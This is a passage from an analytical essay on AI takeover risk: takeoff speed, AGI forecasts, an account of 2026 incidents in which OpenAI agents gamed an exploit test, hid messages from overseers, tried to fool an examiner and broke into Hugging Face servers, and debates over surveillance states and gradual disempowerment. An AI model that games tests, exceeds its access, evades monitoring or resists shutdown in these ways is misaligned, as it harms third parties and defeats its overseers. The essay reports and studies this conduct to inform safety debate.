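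Christiano's slow takeoff would still feel extremely fast. World output would double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. But a slow takeoff would give governments and firms several years with systems nearly as good as AGI, and several competing developers would probably have them. That makes a surprise takeover by one system less likely and leaves more time for people to misuse AI. A slow takeoff therefore favours the claim that human control comes first.

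Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect even slower change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. It argues that the later stages take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners rearranged whole buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody will give an AI system important powers until it has done well in less important roles.

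This argument works well for hospitals and banks but less well for AI research, because AI companies use their own new models immediately and don't need to persuade anyone else. Requiring a system to prove itself in small roles also wouldn't stop one that was waiting for its chance, since it would do well in all of them. But a takeover also needs power stations, factories and weapons, and those do change slowly. Public resistance can slow this further. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

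Another argument is that AI systems of limited power would gain more by cooperating. Suppose a system could expect to end up with 5% of the world's wealth by working and trading within the law, while an attempt to seize everything had a 1% chance of success and would get it deleted if it failed. The attempt would then be worth a fifth as much as working and trading. AI systems might also want to keep laws that protect property, because newer systems will one day be stronger and could otherwise take what they own.

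The argument works best while there are many AI systems and none is much stronger than the rest. If the chance of a successful attack rose from 1% to 50%, the same system would do better to attack, and until then it would have behaved just as Bostrom predicted. Several systems could also agree to take everything and share it among themselves. Peaceful trade might not protect people for long if their work became worthless and they owned only a tiny share of what the machines produced. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a larger *k*, but it doesn't rule out a takeover.

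AI researchers as a group are undecided about whether AI would lead to explosive technological progress. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent considered the argument that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years, once AI did nearly all research, about as likely to be right as wrong. That answer has hardly changed since 2016.

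### From 2017 to AGI

Human control comes first only if *s* + *e* is less than *g*. Adequate tools existed in Xinjiang by about 2017, but probably not in the United States until about 2025. The time available after those dates depends on when AGI arrives, and forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has questions on two kinds of general AI. Its "weakly general" system must pass a fairly easy test of conversation, a school mathematics exam, a test of ambiguous sentences and an old video game. The stricter version must pass a much harder conversation test and assemble a model car with a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

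| Forecast | Central date | Years after 2017 | Years after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | 2028 | 11 | 3 |
| Metaculus, stricter version (July 2026) | 2032 | 15 | 7 |
| Survey of AI researchers (October 2023) | 2047 | 30 | 22 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | 2047 | 30 | 22 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | 2050 | 33 | 25 |

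The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, an outcome its experts gave a median probability of 80%. None of the definitions quite matches AGI. The definition of a weakly general system requires much less than AGI, and the researchers' definition requires more because it includes physical work.

The wording of the question greatly affects the forecasts. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two should happen at about the same time. The dates also change as AI improves. A year earlier, researchers had given 2060 instead of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress. The true date is therefore probably earlier than those at the bottom of the table, though the top row describes a system that could fall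 well short of AGI.

Eleven to 33 years may be enough for a one-party state like China to establish control through narrow AI. A government with organised rivals has less time and more to do. About ten years were not enough for Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh. If AGI arrived in 2032, an American government that began in 2025 would have seven years, during which it would have to win or cancel at least one presidential election.

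## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, several hundred copies of two OpenAI models escaped from the computers where the company meant to confine them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The incident is the closest thing so far to a real test of what follows an escape, which the stories of Agent-4 and Sable describe only in fiction.

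OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August. The METR report is by two people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the models write out before they act. So when the investigators describe what an agent believed or wanted, they mean what it had written.

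### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. An agent here is a copy of a model that can use a computer and work by itself for hours or days. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

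Many of the tasks unintentionally had no proper solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore almost fifty times as likely to discuss any one of these tasks as any one of the others. A persistent agent with several days to spend on an impossible task starts looking for another way to pass.

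OpenAI had some warning. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant only to supply them with software. "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" one of them wrote. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, erased the notes and restarted the tests on 7 July, but its incident responders still hadn't realized that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

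### The attack of 11 to 13 July

By the evening of 8 July the new agents had found another way to leave messages. About 1,200 of them eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated examiner would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this examiner, which OpenAI had not set up. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments. Some agents with little time left ran experiments that might help the others, even though doing so ruined their own chances.

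Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests, which could show how the examiner worked. On 10 July one of them found log-in details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined, although METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least one agent called it malicious and refused to take part.

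The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, along with some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers.

Most of the agents then stopped running. A large share of their runs ended at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, and by early that morning all eleven agents that METR counts as the main coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI discovered what had happened only after an alarm went off on 19 July because agents were breaking into its own systems. The next day it connected them with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. It stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models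 had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the break-in to "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. It concluded that the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the examiner worked. Neither explanation involves a wish for freedom or power. METR's fits the attack itself better, because by then the agents could produce the flags and many had decided that their tasks had no proper solution. OpenAI's fits the first days, when agents asked one another for published material about the tests.

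OpenAI traced the habit to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a perfect match. Such probing became more common as training went on. The models also cheated on tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives of AI agents. He argued that this wider cheating makes the problem more worrying. If he is right, changing the hacking test would not be enough to fix it.

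The evidence about motive has limits. Nobody could read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI also chose the dates in scope and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes every important removal. The investigation did not cover whether the agents that took part in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their written reasoning is still fairly good evidence, because they described their cheating in it quite openly.

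### What a takeover would still need

An escaped AI system can't rule anyone using only a few servers that belong to someone else. The table lists six things it would need and what the incident showed about each.

| Requirement | What the agents did | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting computing power | Ran commands on other companies' servers for a few days, while the models themselves ran on OpenAI's chips | Briefly |
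| Money | Used free services and other people's accounts | No |
| Concealment | Tried to deceive an automated examiner, and went unnoticed by OpenAI for days | Partly |
| Copying itself | Shared notes and tools, but no copy of a model is known to have left OpenAI | No |
| Influence over the physical world | Stayed inside computer networks | No |
| Resistance to shutdown | Created spare accounts and left keys behind, but mostly waited when they lost access | Partly |

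At least a fifth of the agents wrote about altering the records of their own work, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In every case METR saw, they aimed to fool the examiner rather than people. The agents went unnoticed mainly because OpenAI wasn't looking. They crashed a service OpenAI used, which a system trying to hide from its developer would have avoided.

The agents barely resisted shutdown. After Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent wrote that it would wait, and another posted on the message board that its log-in no longer worked. But stopping one group of agents did not end the behaviour, because new agents could resume it. OpenAI had erased the first message board on 6 July, and new agents built another within two days, probably because some of their training had rewarded using such channels. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents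 had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

Other tests give some idea of whether a model could copy itself. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which divides the job into parts such as getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more than 50% likely to succeed at least once in ten tries. It struggled with identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

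In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% for two leading models. It added that self-replication would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and nobody is defending the target. The Hugging Face incident weakens this caveat for one step, gaining access to servers, because the agents got onto a real company's servers. It provides little evidence about whether agents could keep a copy running, which was especially hard for the 2025 models.

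Keeping copies running would also be expensive. METR's investigators used AI time with a list price of about $400,000 in six days, mostly to read what the agents had written. At that rate, a year would cost about $24 million. A clever thief might raise that much, but would have to do it without banks, cloud companies or the police noticing.

A system that had met two or three of the six requirements might meet the others fairly quickly, because money buys computing power and can pay people to do physical work. But *k*, the time from AGI to a takeover, depends on the slowest of the six. The agents took over groups of servers in hours, but nothing in the incident suggests that a system could take over power stations or armies at that speed.

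### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI's agents were involved in other incidents too. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another group of them had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. In September the company began to publish such cases under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

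By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). According to the complaint, only 27 of these cases were public (as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has found the same problem.

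A good deal of evidence supports that reply. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a test the institute ran in late July. The agents took 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two tasks, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). None of the actions succeeded, and the institute knows of no harm.

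Anthropic later reviewed what appears to be the same episode, in which its model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company as finding it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. This is stronger evidence of a model resisting correction than anything in the Hugging Face break-in.

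Human error played a larger part in some cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company, which runs security tests on AI models, made up a name for the target of a simulated attack without knowing that it matched a real internet address. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model tried to get into the real site.

The October incident at Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index, most closely resembled the July break-in. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published by Epoch AI, describes three events in which agents in another firm's tests probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the firm, Trajectory Labs, had asked the agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give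 up.

About 40 agents began scanning the site on 20 October. Epoch's staff noticed and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to a person. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, in some of which they claimed to be Epoch employees or auditors. They also set up a shared notice board, as OpenAI's agents had.

One of OpenAI's reassurances is its finding that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. But Trajectory's agents misbehaved even with the model's built-in safeguards on. The comparison is imperfect, because Trajectory says it used a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch did not verify this, and because its instructions practically encouraged the agents to persist.

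These counts do not show what share of runs lead to an escape. OpenAI alone has reviewed millions of runs, so serious escapes may be very rare per run and still happen often. The cases also differ too much to be added together, since a failed log-in attempt is much less serious than administrator control. But they share a cause, which is that several companies have trained models to keep trying and then given them internet access and tasks that were impossible or badly set up.

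### A warning shot

Nate Soares told the Associated Press that the break-in was a "warning shot" and that developers should stop making such systems smarter (ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026)). On this view, a system can be dangerous without wanting power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for years that a robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is switched off.

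The incident supports the first half of this argument fairly well. The agents were only trying to get a passing score, and to do so they obtained stolen log-ins, administrator accounts and a private communication channel. The incident gives less support to the second half. When the agents lost access, they waited, unlike Russell's robot, perhaps because each ran for a limited time and had a goal that ended with the run. A system with a goal that takes years would have more reason to protect itself.

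Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called in September for the industry to slow down, has warned that a far more capable swarm could appear within 6 to 12 months. Given how fast models improved during 2026, a swarm that much better at hacking is plausible. It is much less clear whether it could keep money and computing power for months, or would try to.

Others were much less worried. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune (2026)). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the skills that let models attack computers also help people defend them. He also noted that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful, which helps a company that needs to raise money. That is a fair reason to distrust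 how OpenAI described the incident, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, and METR took no payment for its report.

The strongest reason for calm is that people stopped the agents and then changed their own practices. OpenAI shut down the research model in July. On 25 September it announced that it was pausing the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and three days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November. Companies that react this way to incidents that hurt nobody may well react more strongly to worse ones.

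The September pause is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI paused after another escape, by an agent in a training run on 20 September, two months after the company had begun to strengthen its defences. According to California's complaint, the pause lasted only five days and the work had resumed by 1 October. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and its competitors kept working.

### Why stopping weak systems proves little

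Suppose an optimist and a pessimist disagree about whether anyone could stop an escaped system far more capable than OpenAI's agents. Before July, the optimist would have given a 95% chance that somebody would stop these agents, and the pessimist 90%, since even pessimists thought such agents weak. Because both thought this outcome almost equally likely, a third person evenly divided between the two views should raise their confidence in the optimist's view only from 50% to about 51% after somebody did stop them. The escape is stronger evidence, because an optimist who trusted the companies' defences would have thought it unlikely.

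People also did less to stop the attack than the word "containment" suggests. The main coordinators had disappeared, for unknown reasons, before Hugging Face cut off access, and the attack had been over for six days when OpenAI's alarm went off. A more capable system might also avoid the mistakes that exposed these agents. It could keep its traffic low, avoid writing its plans where its developer could read them, and behave well until it no longer had to, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

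Developers can still learn from weak systems if progress is gradual. Each escape would then involve a system only slightly better than the last, and companies could fix the weaknesses it revealed before the next one. OpenAI has begun to do this by separating its test computers more strictly and monitoring the agents' reasoning. Such lessons are less useful the faster takeoff is, because what a company learns from an escape in July applies in September only if its newest system has roughly the same abilities.

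## Whether entrenched control would prevent or ease an AI takeover

A government that has entrenched itself with cameras and databases may still be in power when somebody is about to build AGI. It might use those tools to stop the project, which would protect people from an AI takeover. But the same tools could greatly help an AI seize power.

### A narrow AI to prevent general AI

In July 2018 Alexey Turchin, who had helped sort AI catastrophes into stages, posted a proposal for a "Narrow AI Nanny" on an online forum. He assumed that nobody would find a way to make superintelligence safe and that no world authority could forbid it. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested an "AI Nanny" that would hold back the creation of anything more powerful than itself. Turchin objected that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent and therefore just as hard to control. His own would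 consist of narrow systems that got their strength from huge amounts of data and a state's resources.

Under the plan, a state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then uses that advantage to take over the world. It sets up a worldwide surveillance system, which Turchin calls "AI police". Finally, it bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along some safe path.

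Turchin thought an intelligence agency in the United States or China was most likely to manage the first step. Its systems might locate a rival's missiles, break its codes or plant malicious software in its launch controls. The agency would also have to know that it was ahead. In 1947, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left the Americans less sure of their lead. Turchin therefore wanted the state to surpass its rivals in spying first. It might then force them to accept inspections without a war.

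The AI police would have to identify every researcher and laboratory able to build superintelligence and put monitoring equipment in each laboratory. Elsewhere they would look for early signs of forbidden work, much as the New Orleans police used Palantir's software to identify likely offenders. Turchin wrote that they would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. He worried, however, that the people in charge might still go unwatched.

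Turchin did not recommend the plan, which he called dangerous and potentially immoral, and he admitted that it amounted to starting a war against the whole world. Timing is also a problem, because he expected any such advantage to last a year at most. In Xinjiang, the police needed up to fifteen months to get their platform working at scale, in a single region their government already ruled.

In the comments on the post, someone who had worked in cryptography questioned Turchin's idea that a secret agency could stay ahead by absorbing public research. He said the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of the public in cryptography and mostly ignored academic work. Turchin asked why, in that case, the agency wasn't close to AGI. The commenter replied that it had mainly hired pure mathematicians, not people who could build AI. He seems to have been right, since American agencies now get their most capable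 models from companies.

The same commenter expected armed forces to build better surveillance but thought it highly uncertain that they would use it to police AI. This objection is more serious, and Turchin largely conceded it in his own post. He thought that anyone who took over the world this way would more likely have nationalist or sectarian aims than want to prevent superintelligence, though they would probably restrict other people's AI projects to protect their position.

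### Surveillance against dangerous inventions

Nick Bostrom made a more general argument for near-total surveillance in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, representing inventions that do good or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if people keep drawing, they will eventually reach a black ball, which will very probably cause devastation unless the world is governed very differently by then.

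In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, might want to use it even if they were certain to be punished. The online essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but if the weapon were this easy to make, a small number of people would be enough to cause one.

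Bostrom argues that to survive such an invention, states would need to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

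Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People might become guarded and conventional if they thought everything they said was being recorded. He thinks some dangers require a strong world government, but if a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

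His argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to AGI. For now, training a leading model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could watch those buildings without requiring anyone to wear a camera. This may not last. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, it would need only about 100 chips a little over six years from now, and inspectors would have to watch a great many ordinary offices.

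Surveillance of citizens also does not stop a government from building AGI itself, which is Turchin's blind spot at the centre. Bostrom makes the same point about other dangerous technologies that tempt states, and says that only an authority above the states could stop them.

### What an AI could capture

The opposite argument is that a surveillance state would make a takeover easier because it has already built much of what an AI would need. To rule an ordinary country, an AI would have to find out who could resist it. A surveillance state already keeps a central database of those people, with their addresses and friends. The AI would also have to act against them in the physical world, which OpenAI's escaped agents never did. Where software already opens checkpoints, freezes bank accounts and sends out patrols, the AI would only have to issue commands.

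People would still have to carry out many of these commands. In Xinjiang the police had orders to follow the platform without question, so they would probably have obeyed a forged alert as readily as a real one. People who have spent years following instructions on their phones may not ask who is sending the instructions. The regime would already have silenced the journalists, judges and opposition politicians who might otherwise have noticed that something was wrong.

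Records made for one ruler have helped another before. In the 1930s, the Netherlands kept an unusually thorough population register that included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews, which the officials who built it had not intended. The occupiers and their helpers killed about three quarters of the country's Jews, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several other reasons for the difference, but the register clearly contributed.

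Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains why concentrated power makes a takeover more likely. An AI that works for a very powerful person or group starts with a great deal of power, so it needs less ability to seize the rest. It also needs less ambition, because the attempt is less risky. Bales offers this as a reason to take the existing arguments for a takeover more seriously, not as an independent argument that one will happen.

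### Two imagined states

Imagine two countries, Centralia and Pluralia, each with ten vital services, such as the police, the army, the power grid and the banks. In Centralia, one automated command system runs all ten. In Pluralia, each service has its own agency, computers and human staff. A hostile AI has a 20% chance of capturing any system it attacks, and it needs six of the ten services to control the country.

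The AI has a 20% chance of taking everything in Centralia. In Pluralia, if the attacks succeed or fail independently, it has about a 0.6% chance of capturing at least six agencies but an 89% chance of capturing at least one. Pluralia would suffer many small failures, each of which would warn the other agencies, while Centralia might get no warning before losing everything.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the agencies failing independently of one another. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals because otherwise unconnected organizations used the same product. If Pluralia's ten agencies all bought the same AI model, one flaw might expose all of them, and the chance of losing the country could rise most of the way back to 20%.

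Centralia also has advantages. It has only one system to guard and can respond to an attack in seconds, while Pluralia's agencies need time to coordinate. Its surveillance might also prevent anyone from building a hostile AI. To make up for its weakness in this example, Centralia would have to make such an AI about thirty times less likely to appear than in Pluralia. That seems possible for an AI built by a few citizens in secret, but much less likely for a foreign AI or for the command system itself.

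Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, would accept Pluralia's slowness to keep humans in control. The paper proposes that institutions have separate, protected budgets and that people deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI could make them faster. It gives no evidence from real institutions that this would work, but the idea fits the example, because staff who still make decisions every day are more likely to be able to run the power grid when they have to switch the AI off.

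### Losing power gradually

The scenarios so far require an AI to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently even if no system ever tried to take it. They say states and markets serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because states and firms depend on people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

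A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and keep most of them fairly content. Historically, this need often led to wider political rights. Even a cruel government would eventually collapse if it kept neglecting its people's basic needs. Firms also depend on people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms mostly employ people to make things that other people want.

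If AI does the work, taxes on AI profits can fund the state and machines can defend it. The government then has little to lose by ignoring its citizens. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People with no wages have less to spend, so fewer firms find it worthwhile to serve them. The richest firms can also use their money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have slowed the shift to AI.

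Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live very well on investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

Oil states give a rough idea of how a government might treat people whose money it doesn't need. Qatar pays for its government mostly with oil and gas, collects no income tax on wages, and gives its citizens a comfortable life but little political power. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when companies found the oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that such a state won't necessarily abandon its people if they have firm control of it beforehand, but people under an entrenched regime wouldn't have that control.

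On this account, exploitation and takeover can be parts of one process. A ruler who replaces 10,000 officials with AI removes people who might refuse an order, but he also loses people who could run the state if he had to switch the AI off. Each replacement gives him more control over the population and less over the AI. Nobody could give a date for the takeover, so it would make little sense to ask whether it came before or after entrenchment.

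Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as an attack by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation and the loss of privacy, slowly weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

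Of the two gradual accounts, Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse, while the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe may keep growing without serving people. A collapsed society probably couldn't keep its chip factories and power stations running, so a catastrophe that came early enough might prevent AGI altogether, and with it a takeover by AGI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as people organising against their own loss of power. Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps before any very advanced AI exists, because people react to what they think is coming. Laws against personalised pricing and protests against data centres are small examples. The objection is a good one for democracies, but it is weaker for a state that can already identify and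 arrest organisers. Narrow tools of control could therefore remove the resistance that would otherwise interrupt the gradual process.

### Owners who keep control

Even if most people lost all their influence, the few who own the AI might keep theirs. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways of losing power. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people can no longer build a good life, and disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A dictator with obedient AI could dominate and incapacitate almost everyone, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, as long as one human being really made the decisions. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting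 this is speculative.

The owners of AI systems would have good reasons to keep control of them, and could try to do so by owning the data centres, limiting what each system may do and using several systems to check one another. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Suppose a ruler and fifty trusted aides each review 100 decisions a day, while the state's AI makes ten million. They would see about one decision in 2,000, and AI would probably have chosen which ones to show them.

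The other part of the reply, that competitors will displace anyone who keeps people involved, assumes that there are competitors. Companies have them, and so do countries with powerful neighbours, but a world government would have none, so it could let people check the machines slowly. If human owners can keep control anywhere, it may be under the kind of permanent tyranny that Caplan feared.

A ruler can also keep his title after losing his power. By the early eighth century the Franks still had kings, but the kings' chief officials, the mayors of the palace, governed. In 751 one mayor, Pepin, made himself king. In Japan, shoguns governed for most of seven centuries while the emperors kept the throne, and in 1868 the emperor's supporters overthrew the last shogun. A ruler whose AI made nearly all the decisions could lose his title as the Frankish king did or regain power as the emperor's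 side did, and he might not know which until he gave an order that the AI had a reason to disobey.

### Whether to build AGI or forbid it

An entrenched ruler has something to lose from AGI, so he might prefer to ban it. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states govern by fear and loyalty, and AI agents feel neither. They can copy themselves and move across borders, and courts cannot imprison them. They would also leave many citizens unemployed and therefore discontented.

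Veitch is right only if the AI is unreliable. Dictators value tanks, which feel no loyalty either. A ruler can delete or retrain an AI, which may work better than prison if he can find every copy. An AI that reliably obeyed would also make him less dependent on ambitious generals. At present AI is often unreliable, as the escapes of 2026 showed, but a ruler who had not seen his own systems disobey might well believe that only other people had this problem.

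The choice also depends on whether rivals remain.

| | The regime thinks it can control AGI | The regime doubts that it can |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could build AGI | It races to build AGI first | It seeks an agreement, and may race if it can't get one |
| No rivals remain | It can build AGI slowly | It forbids AGI |

Turchin's nanny belongs in the bottom right of the table, but every real government is in the top row. Suppose a ruler sees a 10% chance that his own AGI would turn on him, and a 30% chance that a rival's AGI would bring him down if he had none. He will build his own, even if everyone would be safer with no AGI. From the 1630s, the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out of Japan and limited foreign influence for over two centuries. The policy broke down soon after American warships arrived in 1853 with weapons that Japan couldn't match.

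A regime that did build AGI might do so more dangerously than a democracy, because people who report problems under such a regime put themselves at risk. Soviet reactor designers knew by 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. The plant's operating instructions did not warn of this, and in April 1986 one of its reactors exploded after an operator pressed the button that inserted the rods. Soviet television first mentioned the accident two days later, after radiation had set off an alarm at a power station in Sweden.
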